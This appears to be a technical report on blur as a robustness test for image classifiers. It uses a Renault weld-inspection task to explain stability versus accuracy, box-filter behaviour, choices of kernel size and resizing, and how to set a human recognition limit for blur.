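# Blur as a robustness test for image classifiers

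## What a blur test measures, and the weld inspection example

A blur test checks an image classifier by showing it the same pictures at increasing levels of blur and recording when its answers change. An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the kinds of defect found on sheet steel. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to assign classes from labelled examples. For each picture, the network computes a score for every class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the classifier's confidence. If a network returns 0.78 for "scratch", 0.15 for "inclusion" and small values for everything else, it has predicted a scratch with 78% confidence.

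A classifier's probabilities add up to 1 whatever the picture shows. A well-written square-root function raises an error when given a negative number, but a classifier has no such check. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) points out that a network that sorts pictures of animals will return the name of an animal for a picture of a car.

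Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of correct predictions on pictures they held back from training. Those pictures tend to come from the same collection as the training pictures, with the same lighting and focus, so high accuracy can reveal little about how the classifier performs in worse conditions. *RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) gives an example, a network trained to tell six kinds of steel surface defect apart. The network classified 268 of 270 clean test images correctly, or 99.26%. Under a mixture of blur, brightness changes and noise, its accuracy on the same images fell to 87.78% at the mildest setting and 38.52% at the next, where the blur radius was only 1.2 pixels. Because the test mixed the disturbances, these figures don't show how much of the fall blur caused.

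Blur deserves its own test because cameras produce it easily, for example when a production line vibrates or a lens is out of focus. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) works through a published checklist of machine vision hazards that includes a change in the camera's focus. Blur is also easy to simulate, since a few lines of code can replace each pixel of a stored photograph with the average of the square of pixels around it (a box filter).

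### Testing a relation between two answers

Testing ordinary software means comparing its output with the right answer, and testers call the source of right answers an oracle. Sometimes there is no practical oracle. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. Confirming that no shorter route exists is very hard. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest route back must be as long as the shortest route out. The tester can therefore check the program without knowing the true length, by running it again with the start and destination swapped. If the two lengths differ, the program has a fault.

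A rule of this kind, which links the outputs of two or more runs, is called a metamorphic relation. Passing one is weak evidence that a program is correct. For example, a program that printed "7" for every pair of points would pass the swap test. It would fail another relation that Chen and his co-authors proposed, which requires the distance from the start to a stop on the route and the distance from that stop to the end to add up to the total.

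For an image classifier, the relation is that a mild blur should not change the predicted class. The tester can check this without a label by comparing the classifier's predictions before and after the blur. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (2019) applied this test to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and scored the classifier by its violation rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes. This report instead uses stability, the share of images whose predicted class stays the same. An initial experiment in the paper used the true labels and found that the classifier mislabelled 10.46% of the images after blurring. The rate ranged from 6.0% to 17.7% across classes, so an average can hide a class that blur affects badly.

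To state the relation exactly, write f(x) for the class that the classifier predicts for image x, and B_k(x) for the same image after a blur of kernel size k, where a larger k means more blur. Let L be the recognition limit, the kernel size beyond which people can no longer make the judgement asked of the classifier. Then:

f(B_k(x)) = f(x) for every image x and every k ≤ L.

This has the general form that *CAISAR* (Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues, 2022) uses for checking machine-learning programs: if the input has property P, then the output must have property Q. Here P is the condition k ≤ L, which is easy to leave out. The 2019 work on CIFAR-10 leaves it out when it claims that a perfectly trained model would have a violation rate of zero under any of the transformations it uses.

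That ideal cannot hold for unlimited blur. If a photograph of a sound weld and one of a defective weld have similar overall brightness, enough blur turns both into practically the same even grey patch. A classifier that told the sharp photographs apart must then change its answer on at least one of them, since it can give only one answer to one picture. A perfect stability score at that level of blur therefore counts against a classifier, because it means the classifier gave both welds the same class when the photographs were sharp.

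So beyond L the desired behaviour reverses. The classifier should stop answering, which in a system with an UNKNOWN output means:

f(B_k(x)) = UNKNOWN for every k > L.

Hu and colleagues include the condition in their requirements, which apply only within the range of change that people tolerate. Riccio and Tonella set a similar limit for test inputs, calling an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the classifier's list. They also had 220 human assessors judge the output of five test generators, and found that an altered image can remain valid but no longer fit its original label.

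That last finding matters for inspection because a small hole in a weld will disappear under blur long before the weld does. Someone who looks at the blurred photograph may see a clean seam and confidently pass a defective part. The recognition limit therefore has to depend on whether people can still tell if there is a defect, not on whether they can still recognise a weld. For fine defects, it may come at a small kernel size.

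### Stability, accuracy and confidence

Stability compares the classifier's prediction on the blurred image with its prediction on the sharp one, whether or not either is correct. Accuracy compares the prediction with the true label. Confidence is a number the network outputs and involves no comparison. The three can move in different directions, as in this invented example of five welds, where OK means no defect and KO means a defect.

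| Weld | True state | Answer on sharp image (confidence) | Answer on blurred image (confidence) | Same answer? | Right after blurring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OK | OK (90%) | OK (97%) | yes | yes |
| 2 | OK | KO (60%) | OK (95%) | no | yes |
| 3 | KO | KO (80%) | OK (93%) | no | no |
| 4 | KO | OK (70%) | OK (94%) | yes | no |
| 5 | KO | OK (75%) | OK (96%) | yes | no |

The classifier misses two of the three defective welds before the blur and all three after it. Accuracy doesn't show this change, because it is 40% both times. Average confidence rises from 75% to 95%. Stability is 60%, but that score counts welds 4 and 5 as successes even though both are false OKs, meaning defective parts that the classifier calls OK.

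Hu and colleagues give a real example that is similarly small. They changed the brightness of three photographs to make six altered versions. ResNet50, a widely used network, was right on a third of the images both before and after the change, yet it kept its original answer on five of the six altered ones (83%). They therefore write two separate requirements, one for preserving correctness and one for preserving predictions. The second needs no labels, so a factory can test it on any photographs it has. However, it also counts a wrong answer in the classifier's favour if the blur leaves that answer unchanged.

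A classifier's confidence can be too low or too high. In the steel-defect test, the network gave 223 of the 270 clean images a confidence between 60% and 90%, averaging about 80%, and classified all 223 correctly, so its confidence was too low. For inspection, the more serious error is high confidence on an image that no longer shows what the classifier is supposed to judge.

### The weld inspection task at Renault

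These distinctions matter in a case supplied by the carmaker Renault. The French research institute CEA-List developed AIMOS, a metamorphic testing tool that Lemesle, Varasse and colleagues (2023) presented as an industrial application in *AIMOS*. CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?* describes its use on photographs of rear-axle welds. The tool compared several classifiers on increasingly blurry images, within limits set in advance, and ranked them by stability.

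The task has since become public in a broader form, covering the welding seams of car bodies. As the European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection* explains, a human operator currently inspects these welds, because the safety of the vehicle's users gives the check a legal dimension. Renault wants a classifier that looks at the photograph first and reduces the number of welds the operator has to examine. It has three possible outputs:

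- **OK**: the weld has no defect, and the operator does not need to review the photograph.
- **KO**: the weld has a defect. The operator reviews the photograph, ideally with an indication of where the defect is.
- **UNKNOWN**: the classifier cannot judge, and the operator decides.

The two kinds of error have very different consequences. If the classifier labels a sound weld KO, the operator loses some time. If it labels a defective weld OK, nobody looks at the photograph again. The Foundation therefore requires that a defective weld never pass as OK, and adds that some seams are more critical than others. A classifier that labelled every weld UNKNOWN would meet that requirement, but the operator would still have to inspect them all, so a useful classifier must also label welds OK often and correctly.

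UNKNOWN can be an output with its own probability. *How to build your AI component*, the instructions for a public contest on this task, requires entrants to give a predicted class and lets them include probabilities of KO, OK and UNKNOWN that add up to 1.

A classifier's operational design domain is the stated range of conditions in which it is expected to give an answer. The concept comes from the car industry. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to machine learning in aviation and lists the level of blur among the parameters that a domain may specify for an optical sensor. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese traffic sign, which lies outside the domain of a sign detector built for European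 roads. It also identifies a more difficult region, inside the domain but poorly covered by the training data. A mildly blurred weld can easily fall in that region, and a blur test below the recognition limit is a search for failures there.

The domain is harder to write down than the definition suggests, partly because, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out, engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions. In the Renault domain, the poorly specified condition is blur. The Foundation gives numerical limits for the other conditions: luminosity between 60 and 140 lumens, rotation of the seam by at most 10 degrees either way, and a shift of the part by up to 5 millimetres. It attributes blur to vibration of the production line and states only that the level can be "variable".

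Read literally, that description includes a photograph in which nobody could find the weld. Kaakai and colleagues call such data "novelty": it falls inside the domain as described, but would fall outside if the description included another parameter. The contest organisers supplied the missing boundary in their *FAQ*. An image is outside the domain when it is too blurred for the human eye to see the state of the weld, and the classifier should then ideally return UNKNOWN with probability 1. This boundary is the same as the recognition limit, and it still doesn't specify a kernel size.

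The task has two collections of photographs. The Foundation's current dataset has about 114,000 images of 12 types of seam, and 1.40% of the images (roughly 1,600) are KO. The smaller collection belongs to the 2025 contest, which was open to start-ups, academics and students (IRT SystemX, *Kick-off of the Welding Quality Detection Challenge Confiance.ai*, 2025). The contest's main page, *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, lists 22,851 images of three seams, of which 500 (about 2.2%) are KO. Its technical documentation, *Dataset Description*, gives a total of 22,753. Experts labelled some of the photographs, and line operators labelled the others.

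Defects this rare make training difficult. *Deep Learning Model Explainability for Inspection Accuracy Improvement in the Automotive Industry* (2021), about an earlier weld-inspection project at the exhaust-system maker Faurecia, named the unequal size of the two classes as the major source of low accuracy. Rare defects also distort the scores. On the Foundation's dataset, a program that labelled every photograph OK would miss every defect, yet have an accuracy of 98.60% and a stability of 100% at every level of blur. A classifier that was perfect on sharp images could switch all its KO answers to OK under blur and still have a stability of 98.60%.

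## Blurring the images: the box filter and the choice of kernel sizes

The box filter averages the k × k square of pixels around each pixel. For an odd kernel size k, the square reaches r = (k − 1)/2 pixels from its centre in each direction. If x[i, j] is the value of the pixel in column i and row j, the blurred image is:

B_k(x)[i, j] = (1/k²) · Σ x[i + a, j + b], where a and b each run from −r to r.

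The kernel is the grid of weights, and in a k × k box filter every weight is 1/k². The weights add up to 1, so the filter preserves areas of uniform brightness and changes only places where neighbouring pixels differ.

Suppose a vertical edge separates a dark area with the value 30 from a bright area with the value 180, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). All rows are the same, so averaging over the square gives the same result as averaging over k pixels of one row.

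| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| k = 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 80 | 130 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| k = 5 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 | 150 | 180 | 180 |

With k = 3, the window around pixel 4 covers two dark pixels and a bright one, so the pixel's new value is (30 + 30 + 180)/3 = 80. The single jump of 150 becomes three steps of 50, or five steps of 30 with k = 5.

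Small spots fade much faster than edges, so a small hole in a weld disappears before the seam does. A single dark pixel of value 30 in a bright area of value 180 is 150 darker than its surroundings. The blur spreads that difference over k² pixels, which leaves 16.7 at k = 3, 6 at k = 5 and 0.34 at k = 21. Image files normally store whole numbers, so at k = 21 the difference rounds to zero, while a long edge of the same contrast remains as a ramp 21 pixels wide.

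### How a box blur can create false detail

Mathematically, an image is a sum of stripe patterns with different spacings and directions. A filter's frequency response gives the factor by which it multiplies the contrast of each pattern. For stripes that vary along one axis, the response of the box filter is

H(f) = sin(πkf) / (k sin(πf)),

where f is the number of repeats per pixel, between 0 and 0.5, and H(0) = 1. *Moving Average Filters*, a chapter of The Scientist and Engineer's Guide to Digital Signal Processing, gives this formula for the one-dimensional version of the filter.

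The response first reaches zero at f = 1/k, the frequency of stripes that repeat every k pixels. Each window then covers exactly one repeat, so all the averages are equal and the stripes disappear. For slightly finer stripes, H is negative and the light and dark bands swap places. The smallest example is a row of alternating pixels, 0, 90, 0, 90, with k = 3. The window around a dark pixel contains 90, 0 and 90, which average 60, while the window around a bright pixel contains 0, 90 and 0, which average 30. The stripes keep a third of their contrast, but the pixels that were dark are now brighter than their neighbors.

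So a box blur can put a light band where the original had a dark one. It also means that a pattern's contrast doesn't fall steadily as k grows. Stripes that repeat every 6 pixels behave like this, with a minus sign for reversed contrast:

| k | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining contrast | 100% | 67% | 20% | −14% | −22% | −9% |

The pattern is more visible at k = 9 than at k = 7. An image-processing textbook on O'Reilly describes such behaviour as "a bit paradoxical" in a filter meant to suppress fine variation. The pattern matters for weld photographs because weld beads often have regular surface ripples. A classifier might keep its answer at k = 7 and change it at k = 9 because reversed ripples have appeared, rather than because the picture has lost more information.

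A Gaussian blur avoids the problem. It also averages neighbouring pixels, but its weights follow a bell curve, so distant pixels count for less. Its frequency response falls smoothly and never becomes negative. Getreuer (2013), in *A Survey of Gaussian Convolution Algorithms*, adds that in one dimension Gaussians are the only filters of a broad class that never create new peaks or dips.

### Comparing amounts of blur

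Testers usually compare the widths of box filters and other blurs by their variance, the average squared distance from the centre of the kernel along one axis, weighted by the kernel. For k = 3 the distances are −1, 0 and 1, so the variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. For any k it is (k² − 1)/12, the one-pass case of Getreuer's formula for repeated box filters. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, σ, which specifies the Gaussian with the same spread.

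| k | Variance of the box filter | σ of the matching Gaussian | σ that OpenCV chooses for a Gaussian kernel of size k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 6.67 | 2.58 | 1.7 |
| 21 | 36.67 | 6.06 | 3.5 |

The last column comes from *Image Filtering*, the documentation for OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library. If the tester supplies a Gaussian kernel size k without a σ, the library computes σ as 0.3 × ((k − 1)/2 − 1) + 0.8. A "21-pixel blur" in one test may therefore be a Gaussian no wider than a 12-pixel box filter. When σ is set separately, the kernel size only determines where the program cuts off the bell curve. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (2025) fixed the kernel size at 61 pixels throughout its blur experiment and varied only σ.

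Matching the variance also gives a simple check for false detail. Two passes of a box filter multiply the contrast of each pattern by H², which is never negative. The variances of the passes add, so two passes at k = 15 have a σ of 6.11, almost the same as one pass at k = 21. If a classifier classifies the two versions of a picture differently, the shape of the blur has affected it. After four or more passes, the combined kernel looks much like a Gaussian.

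### How well a box filter imitates a camera

An out-of-focus lens spreads each point of the scene into the shape of the lens opening, typically a disk. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich, 2016) simulates this with disk-shaped kernels. It simulates steady movement with a narrow box turned in the direction of travel, and camera shake with an irregular path. Real blur can also vary across a picture, because objects at different distances are out of focus by different amounts.

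A k × k box filter matches none of these exactly. It has the same effect as two steady movements of k pixels, one horizontal and one vertical. This roughly models the vibration on Renault's production line. Vibration along one axis blurs cracks perpendicular to it but hardly affects cracks parallel to it, whereas a square box filter blurs both. OpenCV accepts kernels whose width and height differ, so a tester can imitate steady horizontal movement with a 21 × 1 kernel and compare the results.

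The shape of the blur matters even when its size is the same. In *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023) built kernels for lens faults such as astigmatism and coma, and matched them in size to disk-shaped kernels. They tested 70 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks' ranking changed with the kernel's shape, and they concluded that disks are "weak proxies" for real lens blur. Under the strongest astigmatism, an ordinary ResNet50 lost almost 65 percentage points of accuracy, while a version trained on heavily altered images lost 52. The stronger kernels were larger than the blur Müller and colleagues would expect across a whole real image. They did not test box filters, but a square is no closer to these lens faults than a disk is, so a ranking from a box-filter test needs checking against photographs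 from the actual camera.

A box filter also reduces noise, unlike blur from a lens. Averaging n pixels reduces random noise by a factor of √n, so a k × k box filter reduces it by a factor of k. In a camera, the lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise, so a real blurred photograph is still grainy. At k = 9, the simulated version has only a ninth of the original noise, and a classifier that is sensitive to grain may classify it more accurately than a real blurred photograph.

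The advantages of the box filter are mostly practical. Once the tester has fixed the treatment of borders and colour, a single whole number specifies the blur. A Gaussian needs a σ and a cut-off, and a motion blur needs a length and an angle. Some benchmark code picks that angle at random for each image, so two runs produce different images unless the tester also fixes the random numbers.

The box filter is also fast. When the window moves one pixel to the right, the program adds the value that enters and subtracts the value that leaves, so the work per pixel is the same at k = 101 as at k = 3. The Scientist and Engineer's Guide to Digital Signal Processing estimates that a 100-point Gaussian takes about 1,000 times as long by direct calculation. The box filter's sums can use whole numbers, which avoids accumulated rounding errors and makes the result easy to reproduce on another computer.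 Because k is a whole number, a tester can also try every size up to a chosen limit, which isn't possible with σ because it varies continuously.

The box filter works well for comparing classifiers under controlled conditions, but the images it blurs are a poor substitute for photographs from the real camera.

### Choosing sizes, borders and colours

A box filter with an even side k has no central pixel, so it shifts the image by half a pixel as well as blurring it. OpenCV requires odd sizes for its Gaussian function, but its documentation states no such rule for the box filter, so the tester has to enforce it. A sweep should start at k = 1, which leaves the image unchanged, so stability there must be exactly 100%. If it is lower, some other step in the test is altering the images, for example by saving them as compressed JPEG files.

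For all but the smallest kernels, σ is close to 0.29k, so moving from one odd size to the next adds about 0.58 pixels to σ. Equal steps in k therefore cover the range of blur fairly evenly. Some studies double the blur at each step instead. In *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis*, Kagiyama, Nagasaka and colleagues (2026) blurred 40 × 40-pixel pictures of cells using Gaussians with σ of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6. They scored networks by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, combines missed cases and false alarms, and counts every class equally. Their best network scored 0.917 on sharp pictures. With the blur applied at 40 × 40 pixels, it scored 0.913 at σ = 0.4, 0.843 at 0.8 and 0.598 at 1.6. The three weakest blurs had almost no effect, and most of the fall happened between σ = 0.8 and 1.6, where there were no measurements.

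A remedy that needs little computation is to run a coarse sweep and then add every odd size in the intervals where the curve drops. The box filter is fine enough for full-size camera images but too coarse for very small pictures. Its weakest setting, k = 3, already has a σ of 0.82, about where the decline in the cell pictures became clear.

A pixel at the edge of the picture lacks neighbours on one side, so the program has to invent them. If it uses zeros, the blur adds a dark frame that widens as k grows. At k = 21, ten of the 21 columns in the window around an edge pixel lie outside the picture, and a uniform grey of 180 falls to 94 at the edge and 49 in the corners. The frame could change a classifier's answer. Repeating the outermost pixel or mirroring the picture avoids this. Getreuer chose mirroring as usually reasonable for images, and Kornia, an image-processing library for neural-network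 programs, also mirrors the picture by default. With either method, blurred pixels near the border still depend partly on invented values. At k = 21, these pixels make up 17% of a 224 × 224 picture but only 3% of a 1920 × 1080 one.

OpenCV blurs each colour channel separately with the same kernel. This works for the usual red, green and blue values, but not for formats that store hue as an angle. For example, two nearly identical reds at 1° and 359° average to 180°, which is cyan. If a classifier works on grey images, the tester can blur before or after converting them to grey, because both steps are weighted sums and their order affects only rounding.

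Stored pixel values are not proportional to light. In the common sRGB format, a surface that reflects half as much light as white has a stored value of about 188, not 128. Where black meets white, an out-of-focus lens mixes the light and produces 188 at the middle of the edge, but a box filter applied to the stored values produces 128. The filter therefore dims small highlights, which are common on bare metal, more than a lens would. Converting the values to linear light before blurring, and back afterwards, removes this difference.

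### Blurring before or after resizing

Most classifiers take images of a fixed size, often 224 × 224 pixels, and software shrinks the photograph to fit. The tester can blur the photograph before or after shrinking it, and the same kernel size k has very different effects in the two cases.

Suppose the camera produces images 1920 pixels wide and the software reduces the full width to 224 pixels. Distances in the image shrink by a factor of 1920/224, or about 8.6. A blur with k = 21 on the original then acts like a blur of 21 × 224/1920 ≈ 2.5 pixels at the network's input, which is milder than the weakest box filter the tester could apply there, k = 3. The original would need a kernel of about 180 pixels to match the effect of k = 21 at the input.

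The smallest kernels barely change the network's input if the resizing method is good. Such a method already averages about 8.6 original pixels in each direction into each new one, so blurring the original with k = 3 or k = 5 removes little that resizing would have kept. A flat stability curve over those sizes is therefore a result of the resizing and is almost no evidence about the classifier. If the resizing method samples isolated pixels without averaging, a small blur can change the input noticeably, so the test report should name the method.

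Kagiyama and colleagues tested whether the order of blurring and resizing still matters after correcting for scale. They blurred one set of pictures after resizing, with a given σ, and another set before resizing, with σ × S₀/S, where S₀ is the original size and S the new one. At the strongest blur, their best network had a macro-F1 of 0.598 when blurring came after resizing and 0.580 when it came before. For UNI, a large network pretrained on tissue images, the scores were 0.465 and 0.469. The scaling rule accounts for nearly all of the difference between blurring before and after resizing, at least for Gaussian blur on these pictures.

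Whether to blur images before or after resizing them depends on the purpose of the test. Müller and colleagues resized and cropped their images to 224 pixels first so that these steps would not weaken the blur, which makes sense for comparing networks that share an input size. In a factory, however, the lens and vibration blur the picture before any software shrinks it. A test for the Renault line should therefore blur the original photograph, then crop and resize it exactly as in production.

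Cropping changes the conversion. If the software first cuts out a region 480 pixels wide around the seam and reduces that to 224, then k = 21 acts like 9.8 pixels at the input, four times as much as with the full frame. A kernel size therefore means little without the image width and any cropping or resizing, as in "k = 21 on a 1920-pixel-wide image, full frame reduced to 224 pixels". The recognition limit needs the same details.

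### Sweeps and fixed severity levels

Many published robustness results follow the example of ImageNet-C and use a few fixed levels of blur instead of a sweep. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced this dataset in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applying 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five severities each. Four of these are blurs: defocus, frosted glass, motion, and zoom, which occurs when a camera moves rapidly towards an object. The dataset also offers Gaussian blur as an extra type that developers can use while they are still adjusting a model, but it does not include a box filter.

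A copy of the ImageNet-C code in YAMLE, a machine-learning software package, lists the settings for each severity. A disk of radius R has a variance of about R²/4 along each axis, which makes it possible to convert them to box filters of equal spread:

| Severity | Defocus radius (pixels) | Equivalent k | Gaussian σ (pixels) | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5.3 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.0 | 2 | 7.0 |
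| 3 | 6 | 10.4 | 3 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 13.9 | 4 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 10 | 17.3 | 6 | 20.8 |

These values apply to 224-pixel images. On a 1920-pixel photograph, the strongest defocus would correspond to a box filter almost 150 pixels wide. For images of 32 pixels or less, the code reduces the Gaussian σ to between 0.4 and 1.0 pixels. "Severity 5" therefore means a σ of 6 pixels for 224-pixel images and 1 pixel for the small ones, or about 3% of the image width in both cases.

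Fixed levels make results from different laboratories comparable and prevent developers from choosing the blur that suits their model. But they lose detail, especially once the benchmark combines the levels into one score. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a classifier's error rates over the five severities and divide by the total for AlexNet, an older network. A classifier with error rates of 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% would get the same score as one with 10%, 10%, 10%, 80% and 90%, because both average 40%. Yet the second is much better for a production line with mild blur and much worse for one with heavy blur. A sweep would show this difference and roughly how much blur it takes for the second classifier's error rate to rise sharply.

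Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of reversal in practice in *CNS-Bench*. They used an image generator to add gradually increasing changes, such as snow, to pictures and tested more than 40 classifiers. The classifiers' ranking could change with the strength of the effect. The benchmark includes five published levels and the means to produce any strength in between. They can then find each picture's failure point, the smallest change at which the classifier gets the class wrong. The equivalent in a blur sweep is the smallest tested k at which the answer changes.

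Continuous scales are still rare. *LCA* (2026) averages accuracy over 19 kinds of damage at the same five severities. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) uses Gaussian blurs with σ of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. The lowest value comes from an earlier study, and the other two are half that study's values. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a benchmark for models that control robots, sets the range by kernel parameters, with a Gaussian σ from 1 to 10.

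Researchers also disagree about how much blur is reasonable. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) follows earlier work and runs all its experiments on ImageNet-C and its smaller counterparts at severity 5. *SwordBench* (2026) omits that level because the damage often hides the object and makes classification "impractical". Some published scores may therefore depend on images that no one could be expected to classify.

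## Finding the blur at which the content can no longer be recognised

A classifier should keep its answer up to the recognition limit and stop answering beyond it, so a tester needs to know the limit before scoring a sweep and has to find it without using the classifier. Suppose one classifier's answers begin to change at k = 7 and another's at k = 25. If the tester uses these points as the two classifiers' limits, both are perfectly stable up to their limits and the test cannot distinguish them. A classifier's confidence is also a poor guide to the limit, because a classifier can be confident about an image that shows nothing recognisable.

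A blur limit that depends only on the photographs and the question is the same for every classifier. The tester should write it down before running any of them, so that nobody can change it later to favour one.

### The visual rule in the Renault challenge

The organisers of the Renault contest set the limit by eye, at the point where a person can no longer see the state of the weld. The photographs also come with an automatic blur score. When a contestant asked in the *FAQ* whether a score below 950 meant that an image was outside the domain, the organisers replied that the score is unrelated to how the domain is defined.

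The *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* measures robustness on increasingly blurred photographs and stops when the weld is no longer visible. To test whether a classifier can detect images outside the domain, it uses a criterion it calls broad and informal: "Is the weld sufficiently visible?" A seam can be plainly visible in a photograph that no longer shows whether it has a hole, so requiring only a visible weld allows much more blur than requiring visible defects would.

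Some images are hard to place inside or outside the domain, however its definition is worded. The *FAQ* discusses two that a contestant submitted. One contained an obstacle, but the weld area was still visible, so the organisers placed the image inside the domain. The other was very dark, and they called it ambiguous and placed it just outside. Neither case involves blur, but blur produces the same kind of doubt. For the detection test, the organisers avoid the problem by choosing images that are unambiguous to people. This makes the scores fairer but leaves images near the limit untested. A sweep through increasing levels of blur has to include those images.

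### A pit disappears long before the seam

A small calculation gives an idea of how far apart the limits for a weld and for its defects can be. Suppose a weld has a pit that covers 6 × 6 pixels and is 60 grey levels darker than the metal around it. While the kernel is smaller than the pit, the window fits inside it and the centre of the pit keeps its full contrast. Once k reaches 6, the window can cover at most the pit's 36 pixels, out of k² in total, so the greatest remaining contrast is

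60 × 36/k².

That leaves 15 levels at k = 12 and 3.75 at k = 24. The pit also spreads out as it fades, becoming a smudge 29 pixels wide at k = 24.

A straight crack 2 pixels wide and a seam 60 pixels wide, both longer than the blur window and with an original contrast of 60 levels, lose contrast at different rates. The crack fills 2k of the k² pixels in a k × k window, so its contrast falls to 60 × 2/k levels. The seam keeps its full contrast at the centre until k exceeds 60.

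| k | Pit, 6 × 6 pixels | Crack, 2 pixels wide | Seam, 60 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| 12 | 15 | 10 | 60 |
| 18 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 60 |
| 24 | 3.75 | 5 | 60 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 2 | 60 |

(The even sizes keep the arithmetic simple. A real sweep would use odd ones.)

The pit is easier to see than the crack when k is below 18 and harder to see when k is above 18, so the tester can't assume that one type of defect always disappears first.

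For a square pit with side s and contrast C, the remaining contrast falls to a level T at

k = s × √(C/T), provided that C is greater than T.

If an inspector needs a difference of 10 grey levels to notice the pit against rough metal, the pit remains visible up to k = 14.7, so the largest usable odd size is 13. By the same standard, the seam remains visible up to k = 360. A robustness test that continued until the weld disappeared would therefore include a long range of blur sizes at which nobody could see the pit. Because the contest scores answers against the original labels, a classifier would lose points in that range for failing to report a defect that is no longer visible.

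The limit therefore has to be set for the smallest defect that matters, and someone who knows what the weld has to withstand should decide which defects matter. Halving the side of the pit halves the limit, to k = 7 in this example. The limit also depends on the size of the photograph. The contest includes images of 1920 × 1080 and 960 × 540 pixels. If both show the same view, a pit that is 6 pixels wide in the larger image is only 3 pixels wide in the smaller, so a single kernel size can't be the limit for both.

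The formula is useful for choosing which kernel sizes to try, but it can't supply T, the contrast people need to recognise the content. T depends on the metal's texture, the lighting and the screen, so finding it takes an experiment.

### Two large experiments with people

Hu and colleagues ran such an experiment for a simpler question, whether a picture contains a car. About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. For each of eight kinds of change, including defocus blur, frost and lower contrast, the researchers paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs with versions altered by a random amount. They collected five judgements of every image, 80,000 in total, half of them on unaltered photographs.

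Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to limit further processing in the brain. Participants had to choose "car" or "not car", and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. Qualification tests and sanity checks filtered out people who misunderstood the task or answered carelessly.

Hu and colleagues expressed the limits as an amount of visible change, because the same setting can affect two pictures very differently. Brightening a dark photograph may help the viewer, for instance, while brightening a pale one hides the object. Their measure is

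Δv = 1 − VIF,

where VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the information that a viewer could extract from the original is still there in the altered version. Δv runs from 0, no loss, to 1, total loss. They set it to 0 when the change is invisible or improves the picture.

The researchers then grouped the images by Δv and looked for the point where people's accuracy dropped significantly below their accuracy on the originals. This point was 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.84 for frost and 0.77 for contrast, so people could still recognise cars when blur had removed nearly all the information that VIF measures. A separate limit, based on whether people gave the same answer as before the blur, was 0.94.

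These numbers set the range of blur for the study's two requirements:

- For blur with Δv up to 0.98, the classifier must be at least as accurate on blurred images as on the originals.
- For blur with Δv up to 0.94, the classifier must keep its original answer as often as it does on images that have barely changed.

A program can check both requirements by drawing random batches of photographs, blurring them within the range and comparing the scores. None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came close. The best network under defocus blur reached an accuracy of 99.50%, but it needed 99.77%.

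The design is a good model for a weld experiment, but its numerical limits don't apply to welds. The limit for frost changed from 0.84 to 0.61 even between two collections of everyday pictures. Δv is also a poor measure for small defects if the tester computes it over a whole photograph. The 6 × 6 pit covers 36 of about 2 million pixels in a 1920 × 1080 image, so losing it hardly changes Δv. For welds, it makes more sense to state the limit as a kernel size, along with the image width and defect size.

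The statistical rule is a bigger worry because it places the limit where a drop in accuracy becomes significant, so less data tends to produce a limit that allows more blur. Suppose people find 95% of defects in sharp photographs but only 8 out of 10 in blurred ones. Even if blur had no effect, a result that low would happen about 9% of the time, so the drop isn't significant at the usual 5% level and the limit moves to a heavier blur. The same drop would be clearly significant with 80 out of 100. Where a missed defect is dangerous, a level of blur should fall within the limit only if the data show that people can still do the task.

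*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, measured the full curve of human accuracy as images degrade. In the study, 7,718 participants sorted pictures altered in 14 ways into 16 categories. The researchers chose the strength of each change at random instead of using fixed levels. For Gaussian blur, their images covered 97% of the range from no loss to total loss, compared with 56% for ImageNet-C.

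In every plotted case, people's accuracy fell slowly at first and then much faster after a turning point. This helps in setting a blur limit, because on the steep part of the curve a somewhat stricter or looser accuracy threshold changes the limit only a little.

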